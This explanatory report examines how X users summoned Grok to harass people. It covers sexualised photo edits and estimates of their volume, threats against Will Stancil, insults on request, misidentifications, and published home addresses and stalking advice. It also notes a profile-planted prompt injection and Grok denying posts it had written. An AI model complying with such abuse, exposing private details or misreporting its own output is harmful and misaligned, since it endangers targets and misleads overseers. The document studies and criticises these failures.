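The closest evidence is about image edits. Fontana and colleagues found that 75% of their confirmed cases involved two or more kinds of edit, and that many of these edits could look harmless on their own. They recommend that platforms assess the whole conversation, including the original picture. That would help with a series of edits in one thread, but not when fifty people each request an edit in a separate thread.

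Studies that examine replies one at a time would also miss a pile-on like the café owner's. Migliarini and colleagues used a program to score each of Grok's replies for toxicity, and it flagged 0.09% of them. The fifty replies to the café owner would add nothing to that count because each one is mild. Random sampling hides the pattern too, since a sample of one request in ten, the rate Wack and Warren used, would catch about five of the fifty. The claim that separate mild requests can add up to a pile-on is therefore an inference, and how often this happens is unknown.

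An agent makes this kind of attack easier to detect in one respect. A single account wrote all fifty of these replies and its operator received every request, whereas fifty strangers writing their own remarks would have no common author.

### Is "amplifier" the right word?

An agent's typical reply does not amplify an insult by carrying it to a larger audience. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply got 44 impressions, or times that X displayed it to somebody, and no likes, reposts or replies. They concluded that mainly the summoner reads it. Mei and colleagues recorded even fewer views later in 2025, with half of the replies getting 20 or fewer. Migliarini and colleagues compared replies in the same thread and estimated that Grok's received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than those written by people. An attacker who wants the largest possible audience would usually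 do better to write the insult themselves.

The Grok replies that Migliarini and colleagues collected averaged 38.8 likes each. The median of zero comes from a different sample, but together the two figures suggest that a small number of replies attract most of the attention. These figures cover every kind of request, and a cruel joke may well spread further than a routine answer.

Low reach does not protect a target who gets a notification. An impression count shows how many times X displayed a post, not who saw it, and one of the median reply's 44 impressions may come from the person it insults. The café owner received fifty replies, which matters more to her than how many people read each one. At the median, those replies would total about 2,200 impressions, many from the same few people reading down the thread. A small audience can also be the worst one if it is made up of a teenager's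 classmates or a nurse's colleagues.

An agent can therefore amplify an attack by letting attackers send a target more separate messages with the same effort, even if hardly anyone else reads them. This applies less to someone like the marathon runner, who gets no notification from X and may never see the thread. The thread's low reach gives her some protection, but that ends if a friend sends her a screenshot or an employer finds the thread by searching for her name.

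## What happened when anyone could ask Grok to alter another person's photo?

X users were asking Grok to sexualise other people's photos by May 2025, about eight months before the practice became an international scandal. X blocked some of these requests in 2025 and imposed broader limits in January 2026, but Grok was still fulfilling some such requests in March 2026.

### Requests under women's selfies

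By April 2025, users of X's phone app could press and hold a picture in someone else's post to open a menu that let them edit it with Grok, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok*. Maiberg (2025), in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*, reported on 6 May that people were also asking Grok, in public replies to women's photos, to undress the women. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had noticed the trend. Grok usually answered in the same thread with a picture of the woman in swimwear or lingerie, but it refused to make anyone fully nude. In one refusal it cited the woman's privacy and consent, although it had already altered her photo to show her in her underwear.

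Newcombe wrote in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* that dozens of users seemed to be making these requests and that the practice apparently first became popular in Kenya. When the South African activist Phumzile Van Damme asked Grok to explain itself, it replied that its safeguards had a gap and that a review of its policies was under way. X did not answer reporters' questions. A language model can write an apology like this whether or not the company is reviewing its policies, so Grok's reply is poor evidence of what xAI was doing.

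Within weeks, users were requesting edits that implied a sexual act without removing clothes, so a rule against nudity didn't cover them. One target was BrookeAB, a popular video game streamer. She asked publicly whether she could take legal action and wrote that her main concern was that X's official AI was making suggestive pictures of her face. Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?* includes a screenshot from the trend that had 25 million views by X's count. Grok then began refusing this type of edit.

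The refusals did not end the harassment. In June the British photographer Evie Smith told LADbible that the image edits had become less frequent, but that people had started using Grok to make her uncomfortable again.

### The surge

In December 2025 (on the 29th, according to Newswav), X added a button to its website that let users edit any picture with Grok, including pictures that other people had posted. Roboin expected more people to use the button than the hidden menu in the phone app, because it appeared as soon as the mouse moved over an image. At the time, X had no setting to stop others from editing your pictures, so people could only ask them not to, for example in their profiles. DW reported that a large number of complaints followed.

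On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The @grok account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), the source of these figures, dates the surge in interest to Musk's post. But the website's button was only two days old by then, and press coverage soon told many more people what Grok would do, so the timing alone can't separate these causes.

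Copyleaks, which makes software for detecting AI content, estimated that the stream of images it was watching on 31 December contained about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, according to Indicator. Copyleaks called the estimate conservative.

Two days later, Reuters reviewed ten minutes of public messages to Grok for *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) and found 102 attempts to put people, mostly young women, in bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. Most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so researchers who collected posts a few hours later would have missed many of them.

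### What X restricted on 9 and 14 January

On 9 January (8 January in parts of the United States), X limited image generation and editing through the @grok account to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that these features had been free with daily limits until then. When a Reuters reporter asked Grok to put him in a bikini, it replied that the tool was only for subscribers, according to *Musk's AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026).

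This restricted who could ask Grok for an image but put no new limits on the requests themselves. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* pointed out that someone paying $8 a month could still tag Grok under a stranger's photo. The separate Grok app still made images without a subscription.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

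On 14 January X restricted the content of the images as well. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes its statement, which contained these rules:

- The @grok account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, for any user, including paying subscribers.
- Only subscribers could create or edit images through the @grok account.
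- Where the law prohibits such images, X would block all users from generating pictures of real people in underwear or swimwear, both through the @grok account and through Grok elsewhere on X.

The ban on edits therefore applied worldwide to the public account, while the block on other images depended on local law. Neither covered Grok's own app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The restrictions apparently did not cover X's edit button either. On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still click on a picture and enter an instruction to change it.

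### Early estimates

Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh produced the first widely quoted figure. She analysed the images that @grok posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone. The other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article. Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised.

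Oh's count covers only one day, and the article does not explain how she decided which images qualified. The two figures together imply that @grok posted about 7,900 images an hour, but Conger and colleagues' total works out at roughly 20,000 an hour over nine days. Either Oh picked a quiet day, which seems unlikely in the middle of the surge, or her method missed many images and 6,700 is too low.

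The estimate of 3 million images came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, used an AI tool to help classify them, and identified 12,995 as sexualised. The group applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made in those 11 days and got 3,002,712, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

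Random sampling makes the larger estimate fairly precise, because chance would typically move a share of 65% by less than one percentage point in a sample that size. The figure for children is less certain, because a count of 101 could easily have been anywhere from 82 to 123 in another sample, giving a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Misjudged ages could add error in either direction.

The bigger problem is that CCDH's estimate of 3 million covers all sexualised images, not only non-consensual ones. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted photorealistic people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. CCDH did not examine the requests, so it could not tell an edited photo of a real woman from a picture of an invented one. The 3 million therefore include images with no target, and others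 that people may have requested of themselves, so the number of non-consensual images must be lower.

CCDH also found that 29% of the images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, the picture remained available at its direct web address.

Conger and colleagues at The New York Times analysed 525,000 of the images that Grok posted in the first week of January. One AI model picked out images containing women, another judged whether they were sexual, and the journalists reviewed a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH's headline figure was 3 million, but its estimate for women alone was almost 2 million, according to Newswav, which is closer to the Times estimate.

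The table converts each estimate to an hourly rate.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share of Grok's images | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed people | 85% | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised women | At least 41% | About 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised men, women and children | 65% | About 11,400 |

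The Paris non-profit AI Forensics made a fourth count, which began before the surge. It gathered 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% contained people in little clothing. Of these people, 81% appeared to be women, according to Idec, a Brazilian consumer group. Public figures appeared in 6% of the images, which suggests that celebrities were not the main subject, although the other images could show invented people as well as private individuals.

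All four efforts found that a very large share of Grok's images that winter were sexualised, but none established how many showed a real person who had not consented.

### A count of confirmed cases

Fontana and colleagues tried to measure that, but for a later period. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected 2,039,067 public conversations with Grok, containing 5.9 million posts. X had declined their application for data under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that lets researchers request public data from large platforms, so they set up ten accounts that loaded Grok's replies page at random times each day and retrieved about twenty recent conversations each time. The result is roughly a random sample of Grok's public replies. Requests that Grok ignored would not appear on that page.

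Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of the conversations. The researchers could no longer retrieve the images for 1,436 of these, leaving 50,041. If people delete abusive images sooner than harmless ones, as the quick disappearances in January suggest, some of the missing images were probably abusive.

The researchers then used Qwen3.5, an openly available AI model that can interpret both text and images, to judge whether the user in each conversation had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person. The model also compared the original picture with the new one to judge whether Grok had complied. It answered yes to both questions for 2,643 conversations. One researcher reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526. They used a single reviewer to limit how many people had to look at the images.

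The reviewer rejected 42% of the cases the model had flagged, which is a reason for caution about estimates that rely mainly on automated labelling. People also had trouble with some cases. When three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations, their agreement was substantial but far from perfect. They disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person and whether an image was intimate.

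The researchers think the model missed few cases, because it found about 98% of the genuine ones in that test. But the model had flagged half of the 200 test conversations, whereas in the full data unflagged conversations outnumber flagged ones by about 18 to one. If the model had missed a real case in just 1% of the unflagged conversations, that would add about 470 cases and raise the total by almost a third.

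Consent was hard to establish from posts alone. In 57 of the 1,526 cases, users wrote as if they were the person in the picture, so they may have been asking for an image of themselves. In the other 1,469, they referred to somebody else. Fontana and colleagues therefore report that confirmed cases made up 2.94% to 3.05% of the image conversations they could check, with the lower figure excluding the 57.

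Confirmed cases made up about 3% of image conversations, or one in 33. Images appeared in only 2.5% of all the conversations collected, so confirmed cases were 0.07% of the whole sample, or about one conversation in 1,300. The 3% figure is more useful for deciding whether Grok should edit photos of strangers, while the 0.07% figure describes how much of Grok's public activity is of this kind.

A small percentage also doesn't show how many people were affected. The researchers confirmed an average of 41 cases a day in the conversations they sampled. The daily total on X was higher, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many conversations Grok had.

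Most of the edits changed an existing photo. Users asked for more revealing clothing in 60.4% of cases, a sexualised outfit in 54.1%, and the removal of clothes or more nudity in 42.2%. These categories overlap because many users asked for several changes.

### Who the targets were

Of the confirmed cases, 85.9% had one target and 11.6% had two. People who looked feminine in the images made up 80.9% of targets, and people who looked masculine made up the rest. Fontana and colleagues also used Qwen3.5 for these labels. In a sample they checked by hand, the labels were correct 96% of the time for the number of targets and 99.5% of the time for gender presentation.

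The model also sorted targets by how public they were:

| Role of the target | Share of targets |
|---|---|
| Content creator | 25.1% |
| Celebrity | 23.9% |
| Private individual | 22.7% |
| Other | 16.7% |
| Adult content creator | 6.2% |
| Politician | 5.3% |

These labels are much less reliable. They matched the human judgement only 52% of the time, and the model often confused private individuals with content creators and with the "other" group. The two people who checked the labels also often disagreed with each other. It is hard to tell from a photo and a short profile whether a woman with a few thousand followers is a private person.

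Fontana and colleagues treat 22.7% as a conservative figure because some people in the other groups may have been private individuals. But the model may also have labelled minor creators as private, so the true share could be noticeably higher or lower. The safer conclusion is that many of the targets were not famous. Conger and colleagues similarly found that some of the women in January's images seemed to be ordinary X users.

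The percentages count every appearance, so a celebrity whom users sexualised in ten conversations counts ten times. Even so, no small group of celebrities dominated. The two people the model identified most often, both entertainers, appeared in 28 conversations each. Musk was also among the most frequent targets.

### Why these figures don't show a trend

CCDH's 65% and Fontana and colleagues' 3% aren't comparable, so they can't be used to conclude that abuse fell by about 95% after X's restrictions. CCDH would have counted an invented woman in swimwear, whereas Fontana and colleagues would have excluded her because their definition required an explicit request and a real person. Because of this difference, the second percentage would be lower even if nothing on X had changed.

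Fontana and colleagues also began collecting data five weeks after the second set of restrictions, so they have no earlier rate for comparison. They say they cannot determine whether the abuse rose, fell or stayed the same. During the five weeks they studied, the daily share was mostly in the low single digits, with one peak slightly above 6%, and cases appeared throughout.

Even a matching sample from early January would not show whether fewer people were targeted, because the rate of abusive images can stay the same while the number of victims falls. Suppose Grok made 1,000 images a day, 30 of them abusive, and a subscription requirement then drove away nine in ten users, whether or not they used it for abuse. Grok would then make 100 images a day, three of them abusive. The rate would still be 3%, but 27 fewer people would be targeted each day. Conger and colleagues found that the number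 of images fell significantly after the first restriction, but they did not report how many of the remaining images were abusive.

At the same time, the trend may have been fading on its own, and governments were threatening X with penalties. The best available way to address this would be to apply Fontana and colleagues' two questions to images from before 9 January. AI Forensics collected 50,000 mentions of Grok along with its 20,000 images, so this may be possible if the requests can be matched to the images.

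### What targets described

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress with her cat just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw notifications that people were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She told Reuters she assumed it would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. When she protested there, copycats asked for more explicit ones. She said she felt shame for a body that was not even hers, since AI had generated it.

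Samantha Smith told the BBC about a similar experience. After she posted about Grok altering her image, some women replied that the same had happened to them. Other users then asked Grok for more pictures of her, according to Dawn. An influencer known as BBJess told Bloomberg that the posts about her also got worse after she criticised the deepfakes. Three accounts can't establish how common this was, but they suggest that public complaints led more people to summon Grok against the target, as accusations draw people into an ordinary pile-on, and that people copied abusive requests they had seen.

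The abuse of Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University with more than 34,000 followers, began with mockery in late December, when men asked Grok to dye her hair or put her in clown makeup. She told Columbia Gorge News that it seemed intended to humiliate her and play down her authority. Sexualised edits followed in January after she posted a gym photo, and she saw many of them in the comments on her own page. Grok did refuse one request, which involved sexual violence. "Someone has hijacked your digital body," she told AFP in *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images*, published by eNCA. She said she first wanted to hide, but rage later replaced much of her fear.

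The early edits targeting Dixon would not have met Fontana and colleagues' definition because they weren't sexual. A count of sexualised images leaves out this kind of ridicule, although for her it was the start of the same campaign.

Maddie, a 23-year-old student who asked Bloomberg to withhold her full name, posted a photo of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger asked Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and a second stranger then asked for something more revealing. She and her friends reported the images, but X never replied. When she reported another post by one of the two users, X found no violation. The pictures were still online when Bloomberg published its article.

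Other targets argued with Grok. The Star reported that it often apologised and said it would remove the images, but that in many cases they stayed up. Mikomi, a costume performer who also posts erotica, told Grok in a post that she did not consent and tried blocking it, but neither worked. Some users seemed to treat her existing pictures as permission, and one mocked her for surviving cancer. She said she couldn't leave X because her work depends on it.

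AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes longer-term effects on a 31-year-old woman in Rio de Janeiro, whom it calls Julie. When she gets into a lift full of men, she wonders whether they have seen the pictures, or whether one of them made them. More than 20 accounts had attacked her, only three of them with over a thousand followers, and she suspected they were coordinated. X took the pictures down when she reported them but gave her no workable way to trace the people responsible. She said the police acted as if she were overreacting because the photos were fake.

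Nearly all of these women had some public following, and all were willing to talk to a journalist or post about what had happened. These accounts leave out private individuals who never noticed the images, or who noticed and stayed silent.

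## What has been done to named people with words alone?

X users also got Grok to attack people in text. The worst documented case came in July 2025, six months before the surge in altered photos. The reported attacks are of roughly four kinds: threats and sexual abuse, insults written on request, false accusations or misidentifications, and exposure of private details. Almost all the evidence comes from journalists, campaign groups and the targets, so it shows what Grok has written about particular people but not how often.

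Some of these cases involve public replies on X, and others involve private chats on Grok's website or app. Either kind of answer can help somebody plan an attack, but a public one can also humiliate or frighten the target directly, and other users can add to it.

### The attack on Will Stancil

Will Stancil, a Minneapolis lawyer who ran for the Minnesota House of Representatives in 2024, has a large following on X, where he posts about urban planning and politics. He was used to hostile replies. On 8 July 2025, X users began asking Grok to describe raping and murdering him, and to explain how to break into his house and dispose of his body. Grok had previously refused such requests, but this time it answered them publicly.

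One user asked Grok how to break into Stancil's house. According to *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025), Grok replied with a list of things to bring and used Stancil's posting times over the previous 30 days to estimate when he would be asleep. The same user then asked about sexually assaulting him, Grok gave joking advice, and other users joined in.

By the end of the day, Stancil had counted hundreds of these posts. His count is hard to check because the company began deleting the worst ones, though he had taken screenshots. According to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025), Grok's replies worried him less than the people asking for them. About three weeks earlier, a gunman had killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband in their home.

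Stancil described a "feeding frenzy" in which users kept pushing for something more extreme. His account is some evidence that seeing Grok comply encourages other people to make abusive requests. It isn't conclusive, because Grok had become more compliant with everyone at once, and many of these users may have discovered that for themselves.

### What changed before the attack

xAI had started publishing the @grok account's instructions two months earlier, after Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed that episode on an unauthorised change. Because the instructions were public, outsiders could see one of the two changes that preceded the attack on Stancil. xAI disclosed the other afterwards.

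| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 July | xAI added an instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | A code update brought a set of old instructions back into use. |
| 8 July | Users got Grok to write violent posts about Stancil, and it also praised Hitler. xAI noticed the problem in the morning, suspended Grok's public replies after the update had been live for 16 hours, and removed the 6 July instruction that night. |
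| 9 July | Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users and too easy to manipulate. |
| 11 July | xAI apologised and blamed the old instructions. |

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. The company tested Grok's instructions and identified three that caused the behavior. They told Grok to be blunt without worrying about offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused, and to reinforce hate speech already there.

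This explanation fits the attack on Stancil well. An instruction to match a user's tone has a very different effect in a thread full of people who want to frighten someone than in one about football scores. The abusive posts set the tone for Grok's next reply, and its replies became part of the thread. A private chat has only one user, so a crowd can't influence the replies this way.

The 6 July instruction's role is less clear. It concerned claims that Grok could substantiate, and a description of an assault is not a claim. But the AI researcher Mark Riedl told CNN that a few added words can sometimes push a model over a tipping point, so the instruction may have had effects that its wording doesn't suggest. xAI removed the instruction the same night, which suggests that the company had doubts about it too.

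When Stancil asked Grok why it was now willing to write such things, it replied that Musk had loosened its filters. Like Grok's apology for the altered photos in May, this reply is weak evidence of what the company had done. Stancil also noticed that Grok sometimes denied writing posts it had just written.

KEYT reported that users could still talk to Grok in its private tab while the public account was silent, so xAI could shut down the public channel without taking the whole product offline. The company later said it had removed the old code and rebuilt the system to prevent further abuse. Stancil considered suing but did not plan to leave X, because politicians and journalists still spend time there.

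### Insults on request

The attack on Stancil followed a malfunction that lasted less than a day, but in March 2026 Grok was insulting people on request with no reported malfunction. X users had begun challenging it to "roast" people, or mock them as crudely as it could. One news report collected by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, described this as the latest gimmick on the platform.

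On 10 March a Swiss pensioner asked Grok for a vulgar roast of Karin Keller-Sutter, Switzerland's finance minister. Reuters' *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* (2026) reports that Grok responded with expletives about her and her work, then asked whether the user wanted something more extreme or a different target. A person who had been talked into writing an insult probably would not have offered to write more.

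Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok* (2026) reports that the pensioner asked Grok for the insult and then shared it on X. This could mean that the @grok account posted it as a public reply or that he copied it from a private chat. If he copied it, a chatbot that users can't tag in posts could have caused the same harm.

Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint, and prosecutors in Bern opened an investigation for insult and defamation, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister's chatbot misogyny complaint*. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, argued to Swissinfo that free expression protects offensive and shocking statements, especially about politicians. He described the complaint as part of a trend of politicians calling for tighter regulation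 of AI, and pointed to Turkey, which partly blocked Grok after it insulted President Erdoğan.

That is a serious objection to any rule that stops an agent from mocking people in power, because they would benefit most. It has less force when the insults are sexual and unrelated to policy, and it gives little reason to let strangers have an agent abuse a private person. Keller-Sutter's ministry argued that freedom of expression does not cover vulgar insults, which are a crime in Switzerland. The think tank's own survey suggests that many Americans also hold AI to a different standard than people. In it, 61% thought that people should be free to insult the US flag, but only a minority thought that AI models should be able to generate content that does so.

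Users made similar requests about groups and about the dead. In the days before the Keller-Sutter roast, some asked Grok for vulgar comments about football clubs. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* reports that Grok falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died. New inquests in 2016 found that the victims were unlawfully killed. Grok also produced vulgar posts about the 1958 Munich air disaster and about Diogo Jota, a Liverpool player who died in 2025. In response to an account with Celtic branding, it blamed the rival club, Rangers, for the 1971 Ibrox disaster.

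Vurley (2026), in *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts'*, reports that Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X, which opened an investigation. Sky's journalists noticed that some requests for vulgar comments got no reply, and thought Grok might have been set to ignore certain terms. Bereaved families and survivors could read Grok's posts about the dead, and a rule that protects only the person named in a request would not protect them.

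Grok's public account may also be cruder than its private app. Between November 2025 and January 2026, testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tried the app, the website and the @grok account using test accounts for users aged 13 to 17. They found that the @grok account had looser safeguards, more often reinforced stereotypes and mimicked accents, and kept ending replies with questions to hold the user's attention, much like the offer in the Keller-Sutter roast. The comparison appears to rest on example exchanges rather than a scored sample, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap. The app also gave a derogatory joke about obese people to a test account registered to a 14-year-old, with Kids Mode on.

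### The wrong person after a violent event

People also ask Grok who did something, and a wrong answer can turn a crowd against someone who wasn't there. On 7 January 2026, a masked agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that within hours, X users were asking Grok to remove the mask from a picture of the agent. No software can recover a face the camera never captured, so Grok generated a plausible one. People then shared it as though it showed the agent.

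The agent's face in the picture was invented, but written posts on several platforms gave him a name, "Steven Grove" or "Steve Grove". A real Steven Grove owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, hundreds of miles away, and he looks like the man in the picture. He told PolitiFact (2026) that the posts were wrong about him, and a federal court filing pointed to an officer with a different name. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1334* lists at least two uninvolved men who were reportedly harassed as a result.

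Grok apparently supplied the face, and other users added the name. The people who asked for the picture may have thought they were helping to identify a killer. Their requests didn't mention Grove or contain any abuse, so a filter that looks for hostile language would have let them through.

After two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025, Grok repeatedly credited a man who did not exist, "Edward Crabtree", with disarming one of them, Information Age reported. Ahmed al Ahmed, a 43-year-old shopkeeper, had actually disarmed the gunman.

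Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, reports that the false name came from a website created on the day of the attack. Indicator found that the site had almost no other content and an address that imitated a genuine Australian news outlet's. Grok also misdescribed real footage of al Ahmed as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree.

In the first hours after an attack, a web search finds little reliable reporting to compete with a planted page. This probably explains Grok's mistake, though it does not establish which sources Grok used. The mistake did limited harm because it only took credit away from al Ahmed. If the site had named an innocent person as a gunman, Grok could have repeated the accusation and exposed that person to threats.

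In August 2026, text that users had planted in their profiles led Grok to post false accusations about Elon Musk, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026).

### Private details in public replies

Doxxing usually requires someone who wants to do it, but Grok has published personal information when the user had no apparent wish to harm the target.

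In November 2025 Dave Portnoy, the founder of the sports media company Barstool Sports, posted a photo of his front lawn after vandals defaced it over a college football rivalry. The photo showed no address. Another user liked the mailbox and asked Grok where the picture was taken. Wilkins reported in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address* that Grok replied publicly with what appeared to be Portnoy's full address. Wilkins checked the address on Google Street View and found what seemed to be the same yard.

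The reply was still up when Wilkins wrote about it, and by X's count more than 1.3 million people had seen it. Most Grok replies reach very few people, but this one appeared under a celebrity's post.

In February 2026, Grok publicly gave the legal name and birthdate of the adult performer Siri Dahl, which nobody had asked for and which she had worked to keep private. The 404 Media podcast episode *Ring Is Just Getting Started* discusses the case. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, Dahl said that impersonation accounts then appeared, along with reposts of stolen content under her legal name. Performers who use a stage name may depend on it to keep stalkers away from their home and family.

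A rule against doxxing requests would not have prevented the exposure of Dahl's details, because no one made such a request. It might not have prevented the exposure of Portnoy's either, because the user asked about a place. To catch both, the operator would have to check what Grok is about to publish about a person, whatever the user asked.

### Home addresses in private chat

Journalists have tested private chats more systematically. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (December 2025) describes a test in which Harrison Dupré gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses. Grok returned a current home address for ten of them, an outdated one for seven and a work address for four. In about a dozen cases it gave details of other people, often with similar names, which could send a stalker to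 the wrong person's home. It refused outright only once.

Grok often volunteered phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives as well. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests and cited privacy.

Much of this information was already for sale in the United States, where data brokers collect public records and sell profiles of individuals, often for a few dollars. Grok made the search easier by combining these records with social media profiles and workplace websites in a single answer. Thirty-three names are too few for a precise success rate, and results would probably differ in countries where data brokers have less to sell.

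Other chatbots may decline to give an address but explain where to find one. For *Dear Chatbots* (2026), Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for someone's home address in January 2026, and all four refused. Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to look. Gemini named several websites that sell such information. ChatGPT at first described only general types of sources, with warnings about the law, but named ten data brokers when Sherman asked a third question.

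Sherman didn't give the chatbots a name to look up, so his first question was an easier test than Harrison Dupré's. His follow-up questions are more informative. Gemini and ChatGPT described steps that would take more time and perhaps some money, whereas Grok supplied the address itself. The extra work might deter somebody acting on a moment's anger, but it would be a small obstacle for a determined stalker.

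### Advice for stalkers in private chat

For *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*, Harrison Dupré asked Grok how a stalker would pursue a former partner. Grok wrote a staged plan, from covert tracking to physical violence, and recommended specific spyware. Support organisations publish some information of this kind because it can help potential victims recognise the danger. Harrison Dupré judged that the detail and product recommendations were more useful to a stalker than to a potential victim.

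Other requests did not mention stalking. When asked how to "accidentally" meet a classmate, Grok suggested finding out her timetable and offered to plan the timing. When Harrison Dupré named a university and said the invented classmate was an athlete, Grok used match schedules and social media to make the plan more specific. In another test, it supplied map links to hotels where a pop star might be staying. It declined to help the user meet a professional athlete at his home, but then described the house and suggested places to find him.

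ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined to give the stalking plan, and the other leading chatbots also resisted the later requests. A journalist chose these few prompts, and a chatbot that refuses them may still fail in a longer conversation. Harrison Dupré notes that in the same week, US prosecutors alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a violent stalker.

Nobody can safely repeat the address tests in public threads, because every success would publish a stranger's address. Results from private chat may not carry over exactly, since the @grok account has its own instructions and writes shorter replies. But that account has already published an estimate of when Stancil would be asleep and what appeared to be Portnoy's address.

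## How often are agents summoned to attack, and how often to help?

The most direct count of how often people summon Grok to attack somebody comes from Bobek and colleagues, who classed 0.4% of requests to Grok as harassment and 54.4% as requests for information or fact-checks.

### What the 0.4% covers

Bobek and colleagues searched in one-minute intervals for Grok's replies from 7 March 2025, the day tagging began, to 28 May. They matched each reply to the request that prompted it, which gave them 169,137 pairs. They then used the language model Gemma 3 to give each request one of nine labels, based on the pair and an earlier post from the thread if there was one. The model labelled about 680 requests as harassment.

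The model's instructions defined harassment as "hostile, abusive, or threatening language", so a politely worded request that could hurt somebody would probably get a different label. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical example for each label.

| Label | Share of requests | A harmful request that could fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | 36.6% | Asking for the name of a stranger in a photo |
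| Verification | 17.8% | Repeating a false rumour about someone as a question |
| Debate | 12.5% | Asking the agent to declare another user a fool |
| Humour | 9.9% | Asking for a joke at a stranger's expense |
| Content understanding | 4.4% | Asking for a sneering summary of someone's post |
| Harassment | 0.4% | Openly abusing or threatening someone |
| Image generation, casual chat and other | 18.4% | Asking politely for a degrading edit of someone's photo |

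The researchers' examples of information requests include asking who is in a picture. Most people who ask that probably want an actor's name, but asking it under a stranger's photo can be the first step in doxxing.

Mislabelled requests could change the total substantially. The humour label covers about 16,700 requests. If one in twenty of them mocked a real person in a way most people would call harassment, that would add about 840 cases and more than double the count.

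### Reasons to distrust the figure

The sample ends seven months before the surge in sexualised images, so it misses the period when abuse was probably at its worst. It also leaves out deleted posts, because Bobek and colleagues dropped any pair whose request or reply they could no longer retrieve. Deletion alone probably doesn't hide a huge amount of abuse. If 15% of pairs had disappeared, and harassment was five times as common among them as among the rest, the true share would be about 0.64%.

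The sample also omits requests that Grok ignored, because the search started from its replies. Mei and colleagues found that about 38% of requests got no answer. If Grok ignores abusive requests more often than others, harassment makes up a larger share of requests than the sample shows.

Other features of the count also raise the figure. The label describes the request, so the count includes any that Grok refused. Some of the 680 requests may also have had no human target. One published example of harassment asks how "you" can be so dumb, and the user may well have been addressing Grok.

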